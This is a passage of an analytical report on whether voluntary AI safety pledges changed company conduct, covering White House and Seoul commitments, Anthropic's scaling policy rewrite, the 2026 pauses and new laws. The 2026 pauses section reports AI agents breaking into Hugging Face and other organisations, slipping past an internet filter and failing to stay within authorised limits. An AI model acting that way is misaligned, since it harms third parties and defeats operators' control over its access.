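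| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had at least 15 months to publish evidence.

The overall average probably overstates how well the companies kept their commitments. They scored 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, by far their best result, but half of them made no models that produce sound or images and got the points automatically. Without the four indicators for that commitment, the overall average falls to 47%. All 16 companies also got credit for another indicator just for belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

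Companies did worst on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but their table of scores gives 23%. The averages differ because Palantir, a data analysis company, has 0% in the summary and 100% in the table. Apart from Palantir, only Anthropic publicly described a programme for detecting insider threats. Secrecy could explain many of the zeros, but each indicator was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

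The 16 companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and eight had no public evidence on this commitment. Secrecy is a less plausible explanation for this score, because a company that wants outsiders to report problems has to tell them about the reward. The average for red-teaming was 35%. Six companies had no public evidence of any red-teaming, including Inflection, one of the first seven to sign.

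### Why early signatories and Forum members score higher

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, the month of the first White House signatures. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's six members averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

The six Forum members were all among the seven companies that signed in July 2023, so it's almost impossible to separate any effect of signing early from any effect of belonging to the Forum. The seventh company, Inflection, scored below the average for the September group. One company is weak evidence, but its score does not support the idea that signing early improved conduct by itself.

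Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledge better fitted the business practices of the first companies to sign. Willing firms often sign first, and the pledge's text makes that likely here. The July version defined its scope by naming models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Several of its promises are about building and guarding powerful models, which some later signatories hardly do. For example, a company that mostly builds products on other companies' models has few model weights of its own to protect.

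About 3 of the 34 percentage points between the groups come from one indicator in the scoring method. Companies received one of the 30 available points for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. All six Forum members got it, largely because they were members, and only one of the other ten companies did.

Membership may also have helped companies comply, because the Forum publishes technical reports on how to carry out such commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, ten months after the founders, so their scores should have risen after that if membership made a difference. The study can't show whether they did, because it scored each company only once. Amazon and Meta scored lowest in the Forum, which could be because membership takes time to work or because their practices were weaker to begin with.

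### Compliance that may be older than the pledge

A single round of scores can't show what the White House pledge changed. The researchers' search tool covered anything a company had done since the start of 2023, so a company could earn a point for a practice it had adopted six months before the pledge.

Some of the promises also matched what companies already wanted to do. All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since customers need to know what a product can do before they buy it. Publishing safety test results does less for sales, and according to the scores, only five of the 16 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) did so.

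At least one practice began after the July 2023 pledge. By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that allowed the US AI Safety Institute, which did not exist in July 2023, to examine their models directly. The institute's creation may explain these agreements better than the pledge does, because the other 14 signatories had made the same promise to share information with governments and had no such agreement.

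To estimate the effect of the pledges, researchers would also have to score the same indicators for early 2023, for both signatories and similar companies that did not sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require a report after six months, partly so that outsiders can tell whether companies changed anything.

### The February 2025 deadline

The Seoul pledge is easier to test because companies promised to publish a document by a known date. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of the frameworks. A copy in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)* gives dates for five companies. The list appears to be in order of publication, which gives approximate dates for the others.

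| First published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) |
| Between the summit and February 2025 | Magic, Naver |
| 3 to 8 February 2025 | Meta (3 February), G42, Cohere, Microsoft (8 February) |
| After 8 February, by March 2025 | Amazon, xAI (as a draft), Nvidia |

Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined the pledge on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline (MLex, 2025). This brought the number of signatories to 20. Magic seems to have published its framework already, so it could sign without doing anything further.

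Twelve of the 20 signatories had published frameworks by March 2025. The latest count, from December 2025, was still twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework at all: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

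Of the original 16 signatories, three had a framework when the summit opened and ten had one by March 2025. The pledge can't have caused Anthropic or OpenAI to write their frameworks, which were already several months old. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the summit, perhaps with the pledge in mind.

The deadline best explains why the companies that published in February did so then. Some may have been preparing for European rules, but the European code of practice for general-purpose AI did not appear until July 2025, and nothing in it required them to hurry in the first week of February. The pledge may only have led companies to publish documents they would have published later in the year. For some it probably did more, since they had gone well over a year without following Anthropic's example.

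Companies that did not sign the Seoul pledge offer a rough comparison. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight AI developers and lists no framework for DeepSeek or Alibaba, two Chinese companies that did not sign. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework either. Conditions in China may therefore explain the missing frameworks just as well as the lack of a signature does.

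The pledge seems to have stopped influencing companies once its deadline had passed. Clinical trial registrations stayed above their old level after the journals' deadline because each new trial needed a registration number, while a company that missed the Seoul deadline lost only some reputation. The campaign group The Midas Project (2025) named Mistral among the companies that had fallen short that February, and Mistral still had no framework in December. It came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

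### What the frameworks commit companies to

Under its April 2025 framework, for example, OpenAI tests its models for several dangerous capabilities, including help with biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and the framework then requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI itself judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

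Many of the published frameworks leave out things that the Seoul text asked for. In its December 2025 review of twelve frameworks, METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the 20 signatories (30%) had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count is strict because the Seoul text also allows thresholds based on something other than capabilities, such as estimates of risk.

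The wording is often weak too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, replaced its draft with a full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline. The framework describes thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize", which leaves the company free to use none of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve documents and concluded that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether companies have kept them. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that adopted the best practice of every rival would score 54%.

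At least one framework has affected a product launch. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it strengthened its protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the framework's thresholds. Zhang and colleagues describe this decision as a precaution. The decision is good evidence that a company can act on its own framework, but weak evidence that the Seoul pledge changed conduct, since Anthropic had adopted its framework eight months before the summit. Anthropic loosened that framework in February 2026.

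### Skipped tests and late reports

Outside observers found lapses that a search of company documents would miss. A year after the first companies signed the White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, thought most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly.

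Bug bounties were his main example. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programmes excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's excluded problems with its models altogether. Yet Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks on this commitment for the end of 2024. OpenAI may have widened its programme by then, or the researchers may have applied a looser standard than he did.

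Stein-Perlman also found no sign that Microsoft or Meta tested whether their models could copy themselves. Meta replied that it did not test for this but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyber operations on their own, which could be a precursor. That is a reasonable argument about risk, but the companies had specifically promised to give self-replication significant attention.

A yes-or-no indicator for red-teaming also gives a company the same point for rushed tests as for careful ones. *Transformer* cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

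Companies were also slow to let governments test unreleased models. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that three of four leading developers had not given Britain's AI safety institute the early access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

In 2025 the disputes shifted to safety reports, in which companies describe a model's tests and limits. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and published its first report on the model about three weeks later. Google said the March release had been experimental. But people were already using the model by then, and a report is most useful to them before they start.

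OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Whether this broke a promise depends on the pledge. The Seoul pledge applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so OpenAI's explanation is a fair defence there. The White House pledge of July 2023 covers models more powerful than the "current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4 as part of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the pledge probably covered GPT-4.1 and required OpenAI to publish a report. If it meant the day of release, OpenAI did not have to publish one, and the pledge would apply to fewer models each time a competitor moved ahead.

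## AI pledges under commercial pressure and their passage into law

Most of what AI companies had pledged by 2025 was easy to keep, such as publishing a document or testing a model before release. The harder promise in their safety frameworks was to stop training or releasing a model if its safeguards were not ready, because rivals could use the delay to win customers. Anthropic made that promise in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026, before any of its models had required a pause.

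### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the company's safety framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

If tests showed that a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and stronger security for the model's weights. If it could not provide them immediately, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any equally capable model until the security standard was in place, though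 weak protection against misuse would not be enough on its own to require a pause.

A footnote in the policy's second version said that Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The 2023 original had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic had therefore broadened the exception well before it dropped the promise.

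Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Withdraw the model or delete its weights if interim measures fail, and pause training of equally capable models | Delay highly capable models if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards that it has not matched |
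| Security against theft by governments | Required at the highest threshold for AI research ability | Recommended for the industry |
| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when a model is released | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review | A yearly check that the company followed its procedures | The same check, plus a review of any Risk Report that covers a highly capable model and omits important information |

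The new conditions for a delay are hard to meet. A "highly capable" model is one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic must delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and the duty ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

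If several companies are level and some have weak safeguards, neither condition applies. Anthropic may then continue, but it must explain in a Risk Report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If the argument depends heavily on competitors' actions, the report needs approval from Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a role in the company's governance.

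Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. The rewrite changed its future obligations, so an observer who measured only its conduct would have found no difference between January and March.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' replies

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

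In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic gave other reasons. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but they often didn't. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't enough to show that the risk is high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and said that no company could build some of the safeguards alone. It quoted a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

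Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. If crossing a threshold triggers an expensive duty, the company has a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) illustrates this problem. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and the promise to make a formal case that the risks were acceptable. The removal probably reduced Anthropic's obligations less than its timing suggests, because crossing the threshold would have required a security standard that the company had already introduced, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway.

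The log also lists some small breaches. In the policy's first year, Anthropic completed one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months. The three-day delay hardly mattered, and Anthropic argued that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. But a company that writes its own pledge can move a deadline after missing it, which a drug company could not do with the journal editors' registration deadline.

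Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had reserved this right but concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was abandoning its experiment in voluntary self-government. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that a pause had only ever depended on whether Anthropic's leaders thought it was a good idea.

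Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They prefer an honest, weaker promise to one Anthropic would not have kept, and they value the new Risk Reports, which also cover some models Anthropic uses only internally. They still worry that other developers will weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything comparable. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

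The collective action argument is a good reason to want a rule for every developer but a weaker reason to drop the promise, because the old footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was reckless. Williams and Freund answer that using the footnote would have tempted the company to understate its own contribution to the risk. That may be true, but the footnote also required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger publicly and lobby for regulation before its conduct could count as compliant.

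The old policy had some effect. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers (programs that block dangerous questions and answers) to meet its own standard for biological and chemical risks. This is the company's own account, but it is specific, and the safeguards went into use in May 2025. The pledge failed at the point where Anthropic expected compliance to become very expensive.

Some later changes addressed the criticism. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its listed conditions do not cover. Neither statement obliges it to pause. Another April change is more substantive because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

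### The pauses of summer 2026

Six months after it dropped the promise to pause, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway, and so did OpenAI.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

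OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked the pause to an agent in training that had slipped past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

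The incidents are the best explanation for these decisions. The pauses came soon after the incidents and covered the kind of work that had caused them. Anthropic's old promise can't explain its August pause, unless habits formed under the promise outlasted it. Version 3.0 didn't clearly require a pause either, since its conditions for a delay concern highly capable models and the state of the competition.

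One OpenAI decision is easier to attribute to its pledge. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so the company was doing what it had promised. But its agents had attacked Hugging Face less than four weeks earlier, and it would probably have tightened its controls even without a framework.

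OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files and accounts needs the agent to stay within its permissions, so OpenAI would have risked being sued and losing customers if it had sold a model that did not.

Fear of new federal legislation is a weak explanation, because President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI by mid-September. Fear of existing law is more plausible. Breaking into another company's computers can lead to lawsuits and prosecution, and federal regulators and a senator were investigating the industry by September. The senator's inquiry began after the August pauses, but the Federal Trade Commission's investigation had started earlier, so the companies may already have felt some pressure.

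These pauses were also easier to accept than the one Anthropic had originally promised. OpenAI stopped for two weeks in August to fix a known fault, and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Under the old Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might have had to stop for as long as it took to develop new safeguards, while its competitors moved ahead. The summer of 2026 is good evidence that companies will interrupt their work after an accident, but much weaker evidence that they would accept a long delay because of a danger that had not yet caused harm.

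### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company and called for coordination within the industry and between governments on the pace of development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment on evaluators, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

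Embedded evaluators could see problems during training that a search of published documents would miss. The value of the promise depends on what the evaluators are allowed to examine and whether they can publish their findings without the company's approval.

Anthropic had already written fairly detailed rules for one kind of outside review. Under version 3.0 of its policy, reviewers of a Risk Report may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there, and they should not be teams whose income depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They receive an almost unredacted report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. But the policy required this review only when a model was highly capable and the public version of its report was heavily redacted. In February Anthropic said its current models did not yet need such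 a review, and it was running pilots instead.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control in the one-page document:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, including for hacking and for help with biological or chemical weapons.
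- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator tests the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports and the repairs.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It does not name auditors or specify what they must test.

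On 3 December, about nine weeks after the signing, administration officials met the companies to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for keeping their models out of systems they were not supposed to enter, all by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

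The dates make the accord easier to check than the original page, much as the Seoul deadline made safety frameworks easier to check. They also show that the signatures had settled little. In December, the White House still described hiring auditors as a future task, and the statement reported by CNA named no auditors.

Hiring an auditor by the deadline would still reveal little about the quality of the audit. The companies will choose and pay the auditors, and the reports will go to the companies' own boards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules for auditors could bring it business, but the question is fair. Nestlé also paid for the commission that examined its formula marketing in the 1980s, but that commission published its findings. The accord's four layers do not include publication.

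### The practices that became legal duties

Some older promises have already become law. Pasqua, in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, traces the European Union's AI Act of 2024 partly to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the EU in 2019. The Act's requirements on transparency, accountability and fundamental rights developed ideas from those guidelines. As with the OECD's biotechnology recommendation, this is evidence of influence on lawmakers more than on companies.

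Safety frameworks are more directly connected to later laws. Anthropic says the principles behind its policy and similar ones helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but Williams and Freund also describe the frameworks as a foundation for all three.

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, as the Seoul pledge did, and to follow it. A company may still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would therefore have allowed Anthropic to drop its promise to pause in much the same way as it did voluntarily. A company can be punished for breaking a promise that is still in its framework, but it decides how much to promise.

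The White House pledge asked companies to share information about risks. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports appear broadly consistent with the quarterly risk reports that SB 53 requires and with reports under the European code. Anthropic introduced its Risk Reports after both texts existed, so what looks like a new voluntary practice may partly be preparation for legal duties. Anthropic's public explanation of why it continues despite the risks seems to go further than other companies' reports.

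SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but does not require it to hire any. The European code calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show in another way that it meets the Act's binding duties.

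The penalties differ greatly. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, 3% would be €600 million. The American fines are small for a company of that size, so most of their deterrent effect will probably come from publicity and the investigation that leads to a fine.

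None of these laws turned the promise to pause into a general duty to stop development when safeguards are inadequate. One LessWrong commenter argued that scaling policies had always depended on becoming regulation, and that this was now extremely unlikely, but Anthropic counts the new laws among the successes of its scaling policy. Legislators adopted the frameworks' documentation requirements and left most of the limits to the companies, so both views have some merit.

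Companies also put their legal duties and voluntary promises in separate documents. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework. A regulator who enforces that framework may have no power over a promise that appears only in the company's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy.

Federal policy could also weaken the American state laws. Pasqua describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 intended to limit the states' authority to regulate AI and to establish a minimally burdensome national policy.

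Customers and insurers could require the same practices by contract. So far, however, the accord provides no government certificate or list of compliant companies like the one planned for DNA suppliers, so a buyer requiring compliance would have to write its own standard and find a way to check it. If the auditors' reports become available to customers, purchasing contracts could refer to them.

### Whether pledges delay laws

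Critics often argue that voluntary promises do harm by making legislation seem unnecessary. In Stanford GSB (2019), Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford University, describes this as a motive for companies. A firm that goes further than the law requires may be signalling to citizens, activists and politicians that stricter rules are unnecessary.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) gave voters, environmental activists and government officials information about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then measured whether they still wanted government regulation. The experiments covered six environmental issues, according to *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules, but only when nearly all the companies in an industry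 had joined.

The finding about activists and officials is the most striking, because they might be expected to see through a modest promise. The condition about participation is just as important, because a programme that leaves out a large part of the industry would do little to weaken demand for a law, even if its members kept their promises.

The experiments measured support for regulation, which is only one factor in whether a law passes. They also concerned environmental programmes, and people may react differently to a technology whose risks are less familiar. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, reaches a similar result with a theoretical model, in which the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay can be worth accepting, but it does harm if companies only appear to solve the problem.

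The objection that voluntary pledges delay binding law fits the AI record poorly in Europe and the US states. The EU adopted its AI Act the year after the White House pledge, and California passed SB 53 the year after the Seoul pledge. Lawmakers there seem to have used the companies' frameworks as a model rather than as a reason to wait. They may have acted partly because many Seoul signatories still had no full framework. Both laws might still have come sooner, or been stricter, without the pledges.

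The objection is more plausible in Washington. The accord covers most of the leading American developers, so participation is closer to the near-universal level in the experiments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the White House endorsed "self-policing" while calls for regulation were growing. But the administration had opposed strict rules long before September, as the 2025 order on state laws shows, so the accord may be more a result of that opposition than a cause. Even so, a pledge signed at the White House can give members of Congress a reason to delay legislation.

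Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. On 4 October Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027. The companies' own deadline for internal standards falls just before then, so officials could cite the companies' progress as an argument for or against a law.

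The companies have not consistently resisted regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without regulatory input. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must justify their safety and whether their arguments are good enough. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, although a national law could also benefit it by replacing stricter state laws. Williams and Freund accept Anthropic's diagnosis but think its lobbying has not matched that diagnosis. They argue that a company that drops a promise because only regulation can solve the problem should push harder for regulation.

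## How verifiability and the number of firms change the result

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause mainly because a careful company achieves little if its rivals carry on. The same problem arises wherever each firm bears the burden of its own good conduct and the whole industry shares the benefit. In a simple model, whether such firms can restrain one another without a law depends on how many there are and, even more, on verifiability, which is how easily an outsider can find out whether a company complied.

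### A model of mutual restraint

Suppose n identical firms share a reputation. In each period, a firm can comply with a guideline at a cost of c. Its compliance creates a benefit of b, which all n firms share equally, so the firm gets back only b/n. Suppose also that b/n < c < b. Then no firm would comply for its own sake, but every firm is better off if they all comply.

If everyone complies, each firm receives b/n from each of the n firms, for a total of b, and pays c, so it earns b − c in every period. A firm that cheats for one period saves c and loses only b/n, so it gains c − b/n. Such a firm is a free rider because it benefits from the others' compliance without paying c itself.

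The only penalty for a breach in the model is that the other firms stop complying too. They detect a breach with probability q, and if they do, no firm complies from then on. The threat is believable because once the others have stopped, each firm saves money by stopping as well. How much this deters a firm depends on d, the weight it gives to the next period. If d is 0.9, a dollar in the next period is worth 90 cents today. Losing b − c in every future period costs the firm d(b − c)/(1 − d) in today's money.

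A firm complies if its expected loss from cheating is at least as large as its gain:

q × d(b − c)/(1 − d) ≥ c − b/n

Solving for q gives the lowest chance of detection that makes compliance worthwhile:

q ≥ (1 − d)(c − b/n) / (d(b − c))

Let b = 3, c = 2 and d = 0.9. The value of all future cooperation is then 0.9 × 1 ÷ 0.1 = 9. With five firms, a firm gains 2 − 3/5 = 1.4 by cheating, so the required q is 1.4 ÷ 9, or about 0.16.

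If the industry can inspect only one of its n firms per period, chosen at random, and an inspection always reveals a breach, then a firm in breach has a 1/n chance of being detected each period.

| Firms | Gain from cheating once | Required q | Actual q (1/n) | Do firms comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 20 | 1.85 | 0.21 | 0.05 | No |

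With these numbers, mutual restraint works for up to six firms. Adding a seventh firm raises the required chance of detection to 0.17 and lowers the actual chance to 0.14.

Having more firms makes compliance harder to sustain, mainly because breaches become harder to detect. Between five firms and 20, the required q rises by about a third, while the actual q falls by three-quarters. The required q never exceeds 2 ÷ 9, or about 0.22, for any number of firms, so even a thousand firms could sustain compliance if monitors could catch a quarter of all breaches. Meeting this condition makes compliance possible but not certain, because if every firm expects the others to cheat, they will all cheat, and that outcome is also stable.

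### What the model leaves out

Real firms are unequal. In the example, a firm that received more than two-thirds of the benefit would comply even if nobody else did, because its share would exceed its cost of 2. King and Lenox suggest that DuPont, one of the largest American chemical companies, had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that it benefited from joining Responsible Care regardless of what smaller firms did.

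The model also has no gatekeeper, such as a journal or regulator, that can punish one firm without punishing the others. With 20 firms and a 5% chance of detection, a gatekeeper's penalty would have to be 1.85 ÷ 0.05 = 37, which is more than 18 times the cost of complying. If the gatekeeper checks every firm, a penalty of 1.85 is enough.

Industries rarely abandon a whole code because one member broke it, so the punishment in the model is unrealistically harsh. If the others stop complying for one period and then start again, the expected loss falls to q × 0.9. This is less than 1.4 even if detection is certain, so five firms would all cheat.

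The model does not cover rules that firms gain from following without any threat of punishment, such as many technical standards. It also takes the group of firms as given, so it leaves out adverse selection, in which the worst performers join a voluntary programme because membership helps them hide their poor performance. Lenox (2004) discusses this problem alongside free riding in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*.

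### Responsible Care without outside checks

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a good test because its members shared a reputation and had almost no way to enforce the code. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

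Members assessed their own progress, and the trade association had never expelled anyone for failing to meet the requirements. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another. Among the chemical producers they studied, King and Lenox counted 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996. With 160 firms and one inspection per period, the chance of detection in the model would be 0.6%, far below the required 22%, so the model predicts free riding.

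King and Lenox examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took each plant's emissions of 246 chemicals from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public federal record, and weighted them by toxicity. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry. Firms that were larger, better known, or had dirtier plants were more likely to be members.

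In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter test, which compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test depends on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by only about 2. One possible reason is that the programme made campaigners and regulators pay more attention to the firms outside it. If so, the programme improved non-members too, and comparing them with members understates its effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully or run out of cheap improvements earlier.

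Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised this study for relying on plants' own reports of the ratio of each year's output to the previous year's. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80. Their study, which used employee numbers instead, also found no reduction on average. When they let the programme's effect differ between plants, only a small group had reductions they could attribute to it, and a much larger group had increases.

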